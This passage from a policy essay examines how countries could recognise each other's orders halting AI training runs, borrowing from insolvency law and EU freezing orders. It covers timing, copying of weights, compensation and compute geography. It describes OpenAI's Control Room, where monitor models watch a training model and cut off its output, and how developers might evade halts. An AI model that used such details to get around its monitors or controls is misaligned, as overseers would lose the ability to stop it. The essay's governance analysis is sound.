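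| Whose decision counts? | A court or other authority that controls or supervises the debtor's assets and affairs | An authority on an agreed list, subject to prompt court review at home |
| Which state is the main one? | The one with the debtor's COMI | The one where the developer has its seat, or had it in the past 12 months |
| Who applies? | The foreign representative | The issuing authority, or B's regulator on its behalf |

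Under the first test, an EU withdrawal would qualify at most in part, because it stops supply to one market and does not require a data centre in B to switch anything off. An emergency order under the July version of FRONTIER would qualify. A licence refusal under MONITOR should not qualify, nor should the limits that SAFE would allow on how fast a model's capabilities grow, because these are continuing regulation and recognising them would import much of A's AI policy into B.

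B's main worry would be that A could call an order a safety measure when it really wanted to hurt a competitor or obtain a model. The law could discourage this by requiring A to impose the same halt in its own territory and by excluding any order that demanded payment or the transfer of weights to A. It could also require a written finding of danger above a threshold in B's own statute, perhaps similar to FRONTIER's 50 deaths or $1 billion. B's judge would check only that the finding existed, not whether it was correct. A dishonest finding could therefore be accepted at first, and B would have to rely on A's courts to expose it.

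### Which authorities B should trust

American courts have already accepted foreign regulators in place of courts. In *Tradex Swiss*, the Massachusetts court counted the Swiss Federal Banking Commission as a "foreign court" because Swiss law put it in charge of liquidating the company. A Nevada court took a similar approach in *Betcorp* (2009). Shareholders of an Australian online gambling company had voted to wind it up, and an American company suing it for patent infringement opposed recognition. The judge recognised the winding-up as a main proceeding, partly because Australia's securities regulator supervises liquidators.

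*Betcorp* supports halt orders less strongly than *Tradex Swiss*, because the Australian regulator oversaw the process but did not start it. Both cases show that an order can come from a regulator, but because both were liquidations, they do not show that it can deal with anything other than a company's assets and debts.

In those cases the judges had to work out what the foreign authority did. A halt law could avoid this by listing the authorities whose orders qualify, much as an annex to the EU insolvency regulation lists qualifying proceedings. A data centre owner could then check within minutes whether an order came from a listed authority. The list could include the European Commission, which belongs to no single state, and leave out a ministry that had gained the power to order halts but had no safeguards.

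One objection is that politicians control many of these authorities. An American Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and might halt a company that had angered the White House. Under most of the bills now before Congress, however, excluding political appointees would remove the United States from the scheme. It would be better to make a place on the list depend on court review. For instance, recognition could lapse after 30 days unless the developer had been able to get a hearing in A. If A's courts stopped functioning independently, B could remove A's authority from the list.

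B could also recognise only orders that a judge in A had approved in advance. The judge could act without first hearing from the company, as in the Prince Group case. But prior approval would delay the order when speed matters most, and not every country has judges who can study secret test results overnight. Having a judge review the order soon after it is issued seems a reasonable compromise.

Even a listed authority's order would face the rule that courts traditionally decline to enforce the penal, tax and other public laws of foreign states. In *The Antelope* (1825), US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the penal part of the rule: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Without a statute, a judge in B might well refuse A's halt order on this ground alone. But the rule does not restrain legislatures. B's parliament could pass a law under which a qualifying order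 from A triggers a ban in B, and the judge would then be enforcing B's law rather than A's.

### Which state is the "main" one

A halt law also has to specify which country's order has the strongest effect abroad. The plausible candidates are the country where the developer has its seat, the country from which people control the training run, and the country where the chips are.

In the original example, the first two tests both point to A, but they give different answers once the facts change.

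| Situation | Developer's seat | Control of the run | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and engineers in A, chips in B and C | A | A | B and C |
| Same, but a subsidiary in B directs the run | A, if the law treats the group as one developer | B | B and C |
| Headquarters move from A to D before the order, engineers stay | D | A | B and C |
| The run moves to rented chips in D | A | A | D |

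The location of the chips has some appeal as a test, because chips are large, expensive and hard to hide, and the buildings stay where they are if the developer changes its registered office. But the developer can copy a saved version of the weights to D, rent chips there and continue training, so the main state would change with every new rental contract. A test based on chips alone would also fail in the original example, where A has the safety authority and the evidence but no chips.

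The place of control best reflects who is running the project, but it is also the easiest to dispute. Ten engineers may log in from four countries, and a developer could move formal approval of each step to an office in D within a day. B's judge would need evidence about passwords and management meetings while the run continued. The contested COMI cases in Westbrook's data suggest that A could easily lose such a dispute.

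The remaining option is the developer's seat, which a judge can look up. The July version of FRONTIER would require large developers to register with a new Commerce Department official, who would keep a public register. Other countries could do the same, and a developer that had registered in A would struggle to argue in B's court that A was the wrong country. The law should also count subsidiaries as part of the developer. FRONTIER already combines the spending of affiliated companies when it decides which developers are large enough to cover.

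A developer could get around the seat test by relocating. If it moves its headquarters from A to D a month before A issues the order, and D has no halt law, A's order would not qualify for recognition. The three-month look-back in the EU insolvency regulation would be too short, because a developer planning a long training run could move before starting it. A 12-month period would let A's order qualify for a year after the move. The period should also cover transfers of the model, since the developer could otherwise stay in A and sell the weights to a new company in D. A developer that had moved for honest reasons would lose little from this rule unless A found its model dangerous.

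The rule would not stop a developer that started in D and never had a seat anywhere else. A's order would not have main status, and A would have to persuade B to act under B's own law. This is a serious gap, but closing it would let any country halt any developer in the world, and no government is likely to agree to that.

Many governments would also object that under this rule they would mostly be carrying out orders from Washington and Beijing, because most of the leading AI developers have their seats in the United States or China. They would have more reason to join if the country hosting the chips also had a role. Suppose C halts the run in its own data centre because its inspectors have found something alarming there. Under insolvency law's categories, that order would have no effect in B, but a halt law could recognise it as a secondary order. B's court would then have discretion to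 stop the developer from continuing the same run in B, but there would be no automatic halt.

The risk of rival claims, which led UNCITRAL to prefer a single test, is smaller with halts, because a data centre can obey two orders to stop, whereas two courts cannot give the same machine to different creditors. Difficulty arises when A lifts its order and C does not. The law could provide that each order ends separately, and that B's court reconsiders the secondary one when the main one ends. There should still be a limit on how many countries can use the secondary route. Otherwise, if a developer had chips in ten countries, each government could ask for a halt in the other nine. Requiring a country to have a minimum share of the chips used for the run, such as a quarter, would keep the number to four at most.

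### Who asks for recognition

In insolvency, the person who applies for recognition usually represents the company. Hanjin's chief executive, for example, had its records, knew where its ships were and could promise the court that creditors would be treated fairly. For an AI halt, the applicant would be an official from A's safety authority, and the developer would be the opposing party.

The official would therefore know much less. A developer might rent chips through an intermediary or keep unlisted copies of the weights. A halt law could partly address this by letting the official apply against "any person" in B who hosts the model and name them later. It could also require cloud companies in B to say whether they host a model that A has described. FRONTIER's register of developers would not help much, because it does not record where their models are.

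B's court would also have to decide whether to warn the developer first, since the developer might use the time to copy the weights. If the court acts without notice, it will hear only one side, so A's official should have a duty to disclose the weaknesses in the case. The AI Act's requirement to pass on the company's arguments offers a simple minimum. An official who left out an important test result could lose recognition of the order, even if the model was dangerous. Without such a rule, B's judges would soon stop trusting applications.

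A foreign government's officials may also be unfamiliar with B's court procedures, and state immunity may protect the government if it mistakenly causes a data centre owner a large loss. A halt law should probably protect the applicant less than the Model Law does, and require A to accept B's jurisdiction over claims for losses caused by a wrongful order, up to an agreed limit.

It may be easier to let B's own AI regulator bring the case. Extradition often works like this, with local prosecutors presenting the foreign state's request in court. B's regulator would know the local data centres and could file within hours of a message from A. But B's government could then quietly block a halt by telling its regulator to wait. To prevent this, the law could let A's official go directly to court if B's regulator has not filed within a day.

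Occasionally the developer would want the order as much as the regulator did, for example if thieves had copied its weights to a data centre in B, or if a subsidiary there had stopped obeying the parent company. The developer would then be in much the same position as Hanjin. It could tell B's court how to identify the stolen files and where they had probably gone, and it would have good reason to pay for the application. B's law could let a developer apply jointly with A's authority in such cases. The developer's consent should not replace an official order, because a company could otherwise use the procedure to shut down a former partner in an ordinary dispute over who owns a model.

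## How an AI stay would work, and whether it would come in time

B's legislature must decide beforehand who in B has to stop, and what they must stop doing, once B's court accepts that A's order qualifies. The insolvency stay is less useful as a model here, because two of the three effects in Article 20 of the Model Law restrain the debtor's creditors. Only Article 20(1)(c), which suspends the debtor's right to dispose of its assets, restrains the debtor itself.

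Article 20(1)(c) is therefore the nearest precedent for an AI stay, but reusing its wording would not be enough, because training a model does not dispose of any asset and a developer that sends a copy of the weights abroad still has the original. B's law would have to expressly forbid training, running, copying and moving the model.

### Who has to stop

A will rarely know who in B is going to obey, so the stay should bind everyone the project depends on.

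| Who in B | Must stop | May continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and its subsidiaries | Training, running, copying or moving the named model | Other work, and preparing a challenge |
| The data centre owner | Supplying chips to the job, and letting the weights leave | Serving other customers |
| A cloud company that rents out the chips | Scheduling the job, or opening new accounts for it | Serving other customers |
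| Anyone else with a copy | Running the copy or passing it on | Keeping it sealed until the court decides |

A data centre owner often cannot see what a customer is computing, so it may be unable to tell which job to stop. The law could let it comply by cutting off the developer's whole account, although this might also interrupt services that other businesses use. The developer would then have a strong reason to identify the right job, and B's judge could restore the rest of the account.

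The developer should be allowed to save the current weights before the chips stop, as long as the data centre keeps the file sealed. Training can resume from the saved file, so a mistaken halt would delay the developer but destroy very little finished work.

The American bankruptcy stay binds even people who have never heard of it. An AI stay could also bind everyone in B, but the courts should punish only those who had notice. B could speed up notice by requiring every large data centre to name a contact who answers at any hour.

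A judge might prefer a milder measure, such as letting the run continue under an independent monitor. A casework report by Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, describes a similar attempt by European prosecutors involving two restaurants. One country asked another to freeze the restaurants but keep them open. The second country had no rules for this, so its authorities borrowed from their insolvency law and appointed two administrators. Eurojust calls the arrangement highly profitable, but the administrators could oversee only the finances and could not remove the suspects from daily management. The authorities eventually considered selling the restaurants early. A monitor at a data centre would need the power to cut off the chips, because otherwise the developer could ignore the monitor's warnings.

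### How the stay ends

Emergency orders often rest on thin evidence, so the stay should expire unless someone acts to keep it in force. It could last ten days at first. If B's court confirmed it, it would last as long as A's order. A provisional order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would last 45 days. The stay would end immediately if A withdrew its order.

The developer could also ask to resume earlier. A request arguing that the model is safe should go to A's authority, which has the evidence. B's court would handle other requests, such as a complaint that the data centre had stopped the wrong job. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, suggests what A's authority might ask for. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which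 a model learns from attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

### Three ways to start it

The stay could begin at one of three moments. Under recognition on application, as in the Model Law, nothing stops until a judge in B grants provisional relief or recognises A's order. Under a stay on filing, A's official sends B's court a standard certificate and notifies the data centre, which must stop at once, and the judge reviews the matter afterwards. Under automatic effect, as in the EU's insolvency regulation, A's order binds people in B as soon as it takes effect in A, without any application.

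| | Recognition on application | Stay on filing | Automatic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the order before anyone stops? | A judge in B | A clerk in B, for form only | Nobody in B |
| What happens if nobody goes to court? | The run continues | The stay lapses after ten days | The stay continues |
| What is the main risk? | The halt comes too late | A mistaken halt of up to ten days | A mistaken halt that lasts much longer |

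A stay on filing looks like the best of the three for countries that trust each other only moderately. The halt takes effect before the court reviews it, so delay does less damage to safety, and B's judge still makes the final decision within days. American bankruptcy law already works this way in ordinary cases, where filing a petition stops creditors from collecting before any judge has read it. But a company that files for bankruptcy puts its own affairs under the court's control, which discourages frivolous filings. A foreign safety authority risks much less, so the law would have to deter misuse in some other way.

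Automatic effect is faster still, but few countries outside the EU have the shared rules and mutual trust that it needs.

### Freezing orders within 48 hours

The EU also has a system for public orders with deadlines in hours, although it covers only criminal cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2018) obliges 25 member states, all except Denmark and Ireland, to carry out each other's orders freezing property that a court may later confiscate. Suppose a French prosecutor learns that a fraudster is about to empty a bank account in Spain:

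1. The prosecutor fills in a standard certificate, marks it urgent and sends it with a translation directly to the Spanish authority.
2. The Spanish authority has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order.
3. It then has another 48 hours to take the measures needed to freeze the account.
4. Once the freeze is in place, it informs the account holder, who can challenge the freeze in a Spanish court but cannot dispute the reasons for the French order there.

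The Spanish authority can refuse on only six grounds, and it must consult the prosecutor first. For 32 kinds of serious crime, it cannot refuse on the ground that the conduct is legal in Spain. If it misses a deadline, it must immediately explain why and still act without delay.

The regulation might already apply to some AI models. It covers intangible property that someone has used or intends to use to commit a crime, and the listed offences include computer-related crime. A freezing order can prevent the "transformation" of property, and further training transforms a model's weights. A prosecutor investigating a developer for hacking could therefore try to freeze the weights in another member state. But the prosecutor would have to be seeking eventual confiscation, and the regulation excludes administrative orders, so it would not cover an ordinary halt order from a safety authority.

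EU member states have mostly been willing to recognise each other's freezing orders so far. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2026), they recognised over 2,700 between December 2021 and December 2024 and reported more than 200 refusals. That is a refusal rate of roughly 7 percent, although some states sent incomplete figures or none.

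The evidence on speed is weaker. The member states that answered a European Commission questionnaire reported no particular difficulty in meeting the 48-hour limits, but six of the 25 states did not answer, and the Commission gives no measured times for urgent cases. Eurojust reports that the average time to recognise or execute a freezing order ranges from 10 days to several months, depending on the country. These averages probably overstate the usual delay, because they include ordinary orders, which have no fixed deadline, and come from cases in which prosecutors had asked Eurojust for help. Countries also disagree about what counts as urgent, and some treat every freezing order as urgent.

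Incomplete or incorrect certificates account for most refusals, and translations are often poor. Some certificates reach the wrong office because the receiving country divides the work among several authorities. Eurojust supported 723 cases under the regulation in 2025, which suggests that even near-automatic recognition needs people to sort out misunderstandings. An AI version would need a short form in one agreed language, a single receiving office in each country, and staff on duty at night.

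Many freezing orders also arrive too late or target the wrong place. One member state estimated that in about 60 percent of requests the property cannot be found or is worth very little, and seven others reported similar experiences. Data centres are easier to find than money, but model weights may not be.

### A, B and C against the clock

Suppose the developer's training run takes 60 days and the weights take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy them in about 27 minutes. Suppose also that A's official needs six hours to prepare a filing, and that a data centre needs one hour to stop the job after it receives notice.

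| How the halt reaches the data centre | Wait | Share of a 60-day run | Full copies one connection could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | 1 hour | 0.07% | 2 |
| Stay on filing | 7 hours | 0.5% | 15 |
| Provisional relief, as fast as Hanjin's first American order | 4 days | 7% | 216 |
| Recognition with no earlier protection, as slow as Hanjin's in Australia | 49 days | 82% | 2,646 |

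An urgent EU freezing order that used up both 48-hour limits would also take four days.

A four-day delay would be tolerable for most training runs, but a 49-day delay would not. Suppose A issues its order on day 30 of a 60-day run that uses 50,000 chips in B and 50,000 in C. B has a stay on filing, so its chips stop the same day. C requires recognition on application, so the developer continues there at half speed. If C's judge grants provisional relief after four days, the run will have gone from 50 to 53 percent complete. If the judge takes 49 days, it will be 91 percent complete. If C ignores the order, the developer will finish 60 days after it was issued instead of 30.

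An order on day 55 would come when the training run is already 92 percent complete, and the unfinished model may be nearly as capable as the finished one. That is another reason for the stay to forbid running the model as well as training it.

Copying is much harder to stop. A developer with 27 minutes' warning can have a complete copy in another country before a judge has opened the file. Keeping the order secret until it takes effect might prevent this, but faster courts would not. Under the freezing regulation, the issuing authority can ask for action on a specific date, and the receiving authority must keep the order confidential as far as it can while carrying it out. Eurojust uses this for joint action days, when police in several countries search, arrest and freeze at the same time. It advises sending the orders well in advance, and says the freezing took place on the agreed date in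 every such case it supported. A could send its certificates to B and C on Monday and have both data centres cut their outside connections at 6 a.m. on Thursday. The developer would get about three more days of training, or 5 percent of the run, but would have much less chance to copy the weights elsewhere.

B could also slow copying permanently. If it limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 46 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take four days instead of 27 minutes. This limit would be practical for a cluster that only trains a model, but less so for one that serves millions of users. It would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

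### What a developer can do in 35 seconds

Stopping the machines can take far less time than the legal procedure. In November 2026 the American developer OpenAI described Control Room, a system that tracks jobs across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a job's model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI uses the system alongside the sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

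A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If they detect a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the training job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. The 35-second delay comes from a layer that stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it further. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until service returns.

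That last feature resembles a stay on filing, because the job remains stopped until someone permits it to continue. But the comparison with the table is only partly fair. The system stops a model from producing output, which reinforcement learning requires constantly. The earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, may need a different switch. Blocking output also would not by itself stop someone from copying the weights.

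OpenAI also controls the switch. If its managers wanted to obey A's order, they could stop the job in B within a minute, without any action by a court in B. If they refused, the data centre owner would have to cut off the chips or the network. B could require large data centres to install a similar system of their own and test it regularly. An hour would then be a realistic deadline for compliance, although the owner would still need to know which machines the developer was using.

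### The cost of a mistaken order

A stay on filing would sometimes stop a harmless model. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, 50,000 idle chips in B cost $3.6 million a day, or $36 million over ten days. Suppose the order is meant to prevent harm of $1 billion, the lower limit in FRONTIER's definition. Ignoring other costs, the ten-day stay is worthwhile if it has more than a 3.6 percent chance of preventing that harm. If the delay also costs the developer $200 million, the required chance rises to about 24 percent. Governments could reasonably accept such a stay for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but not for one that occasionally gives bad medical advice.

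B could require A to provide security, as American judges can require a bond. Hanjin had no money for that, but most governments would have enough. Arguing about the amount before the stay began would bring back the delay, so each country could deposit a sum when it joined the scheme.

Compensation could follow the freezing regulation. If a Spanish court makes Spain pay damages for carrying out a French order, France must normally reimburse Spain, unless the damage was entirely Spain's own fault. Under the same rule, a data centre owner in B could sue its own government in its own courts instead of having to sue A. The owner did nothing wrong, so it should probably recover its lost rent even if the order was justified. The developer should receive compensation only if A had no reasonable basis for the order, because otherwise A would be paying a company to stop doing something dangerous.

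Having to pay compensation might also make a small country hesitate to halt a dangerous model, since it could owe hundreds of millions of dollars. A cap would help, but the owner would then bear any loss above it.

The seat rule reduces the danger of protectionism. A's orders have the strongest effect abroad only against developers based in A, so A would usually be harming its own industry. A could still use an order to help one domestic company overtake another, and a ten-day delay might be enough. B could therefore refuse a second stay on filing for the same model unless A produced new evidence. Protectionism is more likely from a country that only hosts the chips and wants to hurt a foreign developer, but that country's order would not bring an automatic stay.

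### Secret evidence

A's best evidence might be a test in which the model explained how to make a pathogen. A will not want to show that test to a foreign court, let alone to a data centre owner's lawyers. The freezing regulation largely avoids this problem, because the certificate contains only a summary of the facts and the court in the receiving state cannot hear a challenge to the reasons for the order.

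The developer may lose weeks of work to a stay without ever seeing the case against it. It can contest the evidence in A, but that helps only if A's courts are independent and A lets them see the evidence. A court there could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to examine the secret material for the developer. B's court could ask for proof that the lawyer had done so before confirming the stay for more than a few weeks.

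Authorities do not always follow the rule against reopening the evidence, even within the EU. Eurojust describes a case in which the receiving authority refused to freeze an account because it thought there was too little evidence against the suspect. The authority relied on a bank's written statement that the suspected company was a legal entity and had done nothing illegal. Data centre owners would have the same incentive to vouch for a large customer, and an official in B might believe them.

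### When B wants to refuse

If B has staked its economy on AI, a judge there might refuse to close a data centre on the Model Law's ground that doing so would be manifestly contrary to public policy. Enough such rulings would make the scheme worthless.

The freezing regulation has no general public policy exception. The closest equivalent lets the receiving authority refuse an order if it has "specific and objective evidence" that carrying it out would manifestly breach a fundamental right. Germany and the European Parliament had wanted a fundamental-rights ground for refusal, and eucrim's *Regulation on Freezing and Confiscation Orders* describes the final wording as a compromise that limits such refusals to exceptional situations. None of the 13 states that gave the European Commission a breakdown of their refusals had used this ground against a freezing order.

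But a short list of permitted grounds does not stop countries from refusing for other reasons. Under the regulation, a country cannot refuse a freezing order in order to protect an innocent third party, such as someone who unknowingly bought stolen goods. Eurojust saw authorities refuse for that reason anyway, in some cases by claiming that the certificate was incomplete. A government that wanted to protect a data centre could likewise reject every form A sent by claiming to find a new mistake in it.

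It may be better to let B end the stay openly. B's law could limit judges to a short list of grounds and let a named minister lift the stay by signing a public decision with reasons. Until the minister signed, the chips would stay off and the files sealed. A minister might still protect a favoured company, but would have to take public responsibility if the model later caused a disaster. A would also know that the halt had failed, which is far more useful than weeks of letters about a faulty certificate.

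### Where the chips are

How much these rules could achieve depends on where developers can find chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving roughly 18 percent for all other countries.

| Countries that would carry out the order | Share of compute covered | Share outside |
|---|---|---|
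| The United States alone | 72% | 28% |
| The United States and China | 82% | 18% |
| Every country except China | 90% | 10% |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | 72% |

For an American order against an American developer, most of the relevant chips are probably already under American law, and recognition abroad would cover the rest. For any other country, recognition by the United States matters most, because without it a British or Korean order could cover little more than a quarter of the world's AI chips.

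The United States could also reach chips abroad through the companies that own them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American court could therefore use these companies to impose something like Westbrook's indirect global stay. Some host countries might forbid the companies' local subsidiaries to comply.

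The share of AI compute outside any likely group is still large. In an earlier example, the developer could find only 10,000 chips outside the group to replace its 100,000, but the true number is probably much higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. If 18 percent of that is outside the United States and China, a developer could replace all 100,000 chips by renting a little over 3 percent of the roughly 3 million there.

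Renting the chips would take time, because they are spread across many countries and owners, and a large training run needs fast connections between its machines. But Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a developer with enough money could outbid many other users.

The amount of computing outside the United States may also grow. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that American technology companies are exploring moving some of their computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are competing for it. If neither country joined a halt scheme, developers would have another reason to move there. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to work together on AI infrastructure. Such a coalition could be a natural first group to recognise halt orders, but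 its purpose would be to pull ahead, and its members might be reluctant to stop each other's projects while China continued.

China also has reason to want recognition abroad. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent cloud computing outside China, subject to some restrictions. A Chinese authority that wanted to stop a Chinese developer's run in a foreign data centre would face the same problem as country A.

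Some chips would be beyond any court's reach because the authorities do not know where they are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. American officials are considering technology that would verify a chip's location. This technology would also help enforce a halt, since A's official could tell B's court which building to look in.

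Even legal chips may be hard to track. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. The 60-plus sites together amount to roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, so inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss most of the chips.
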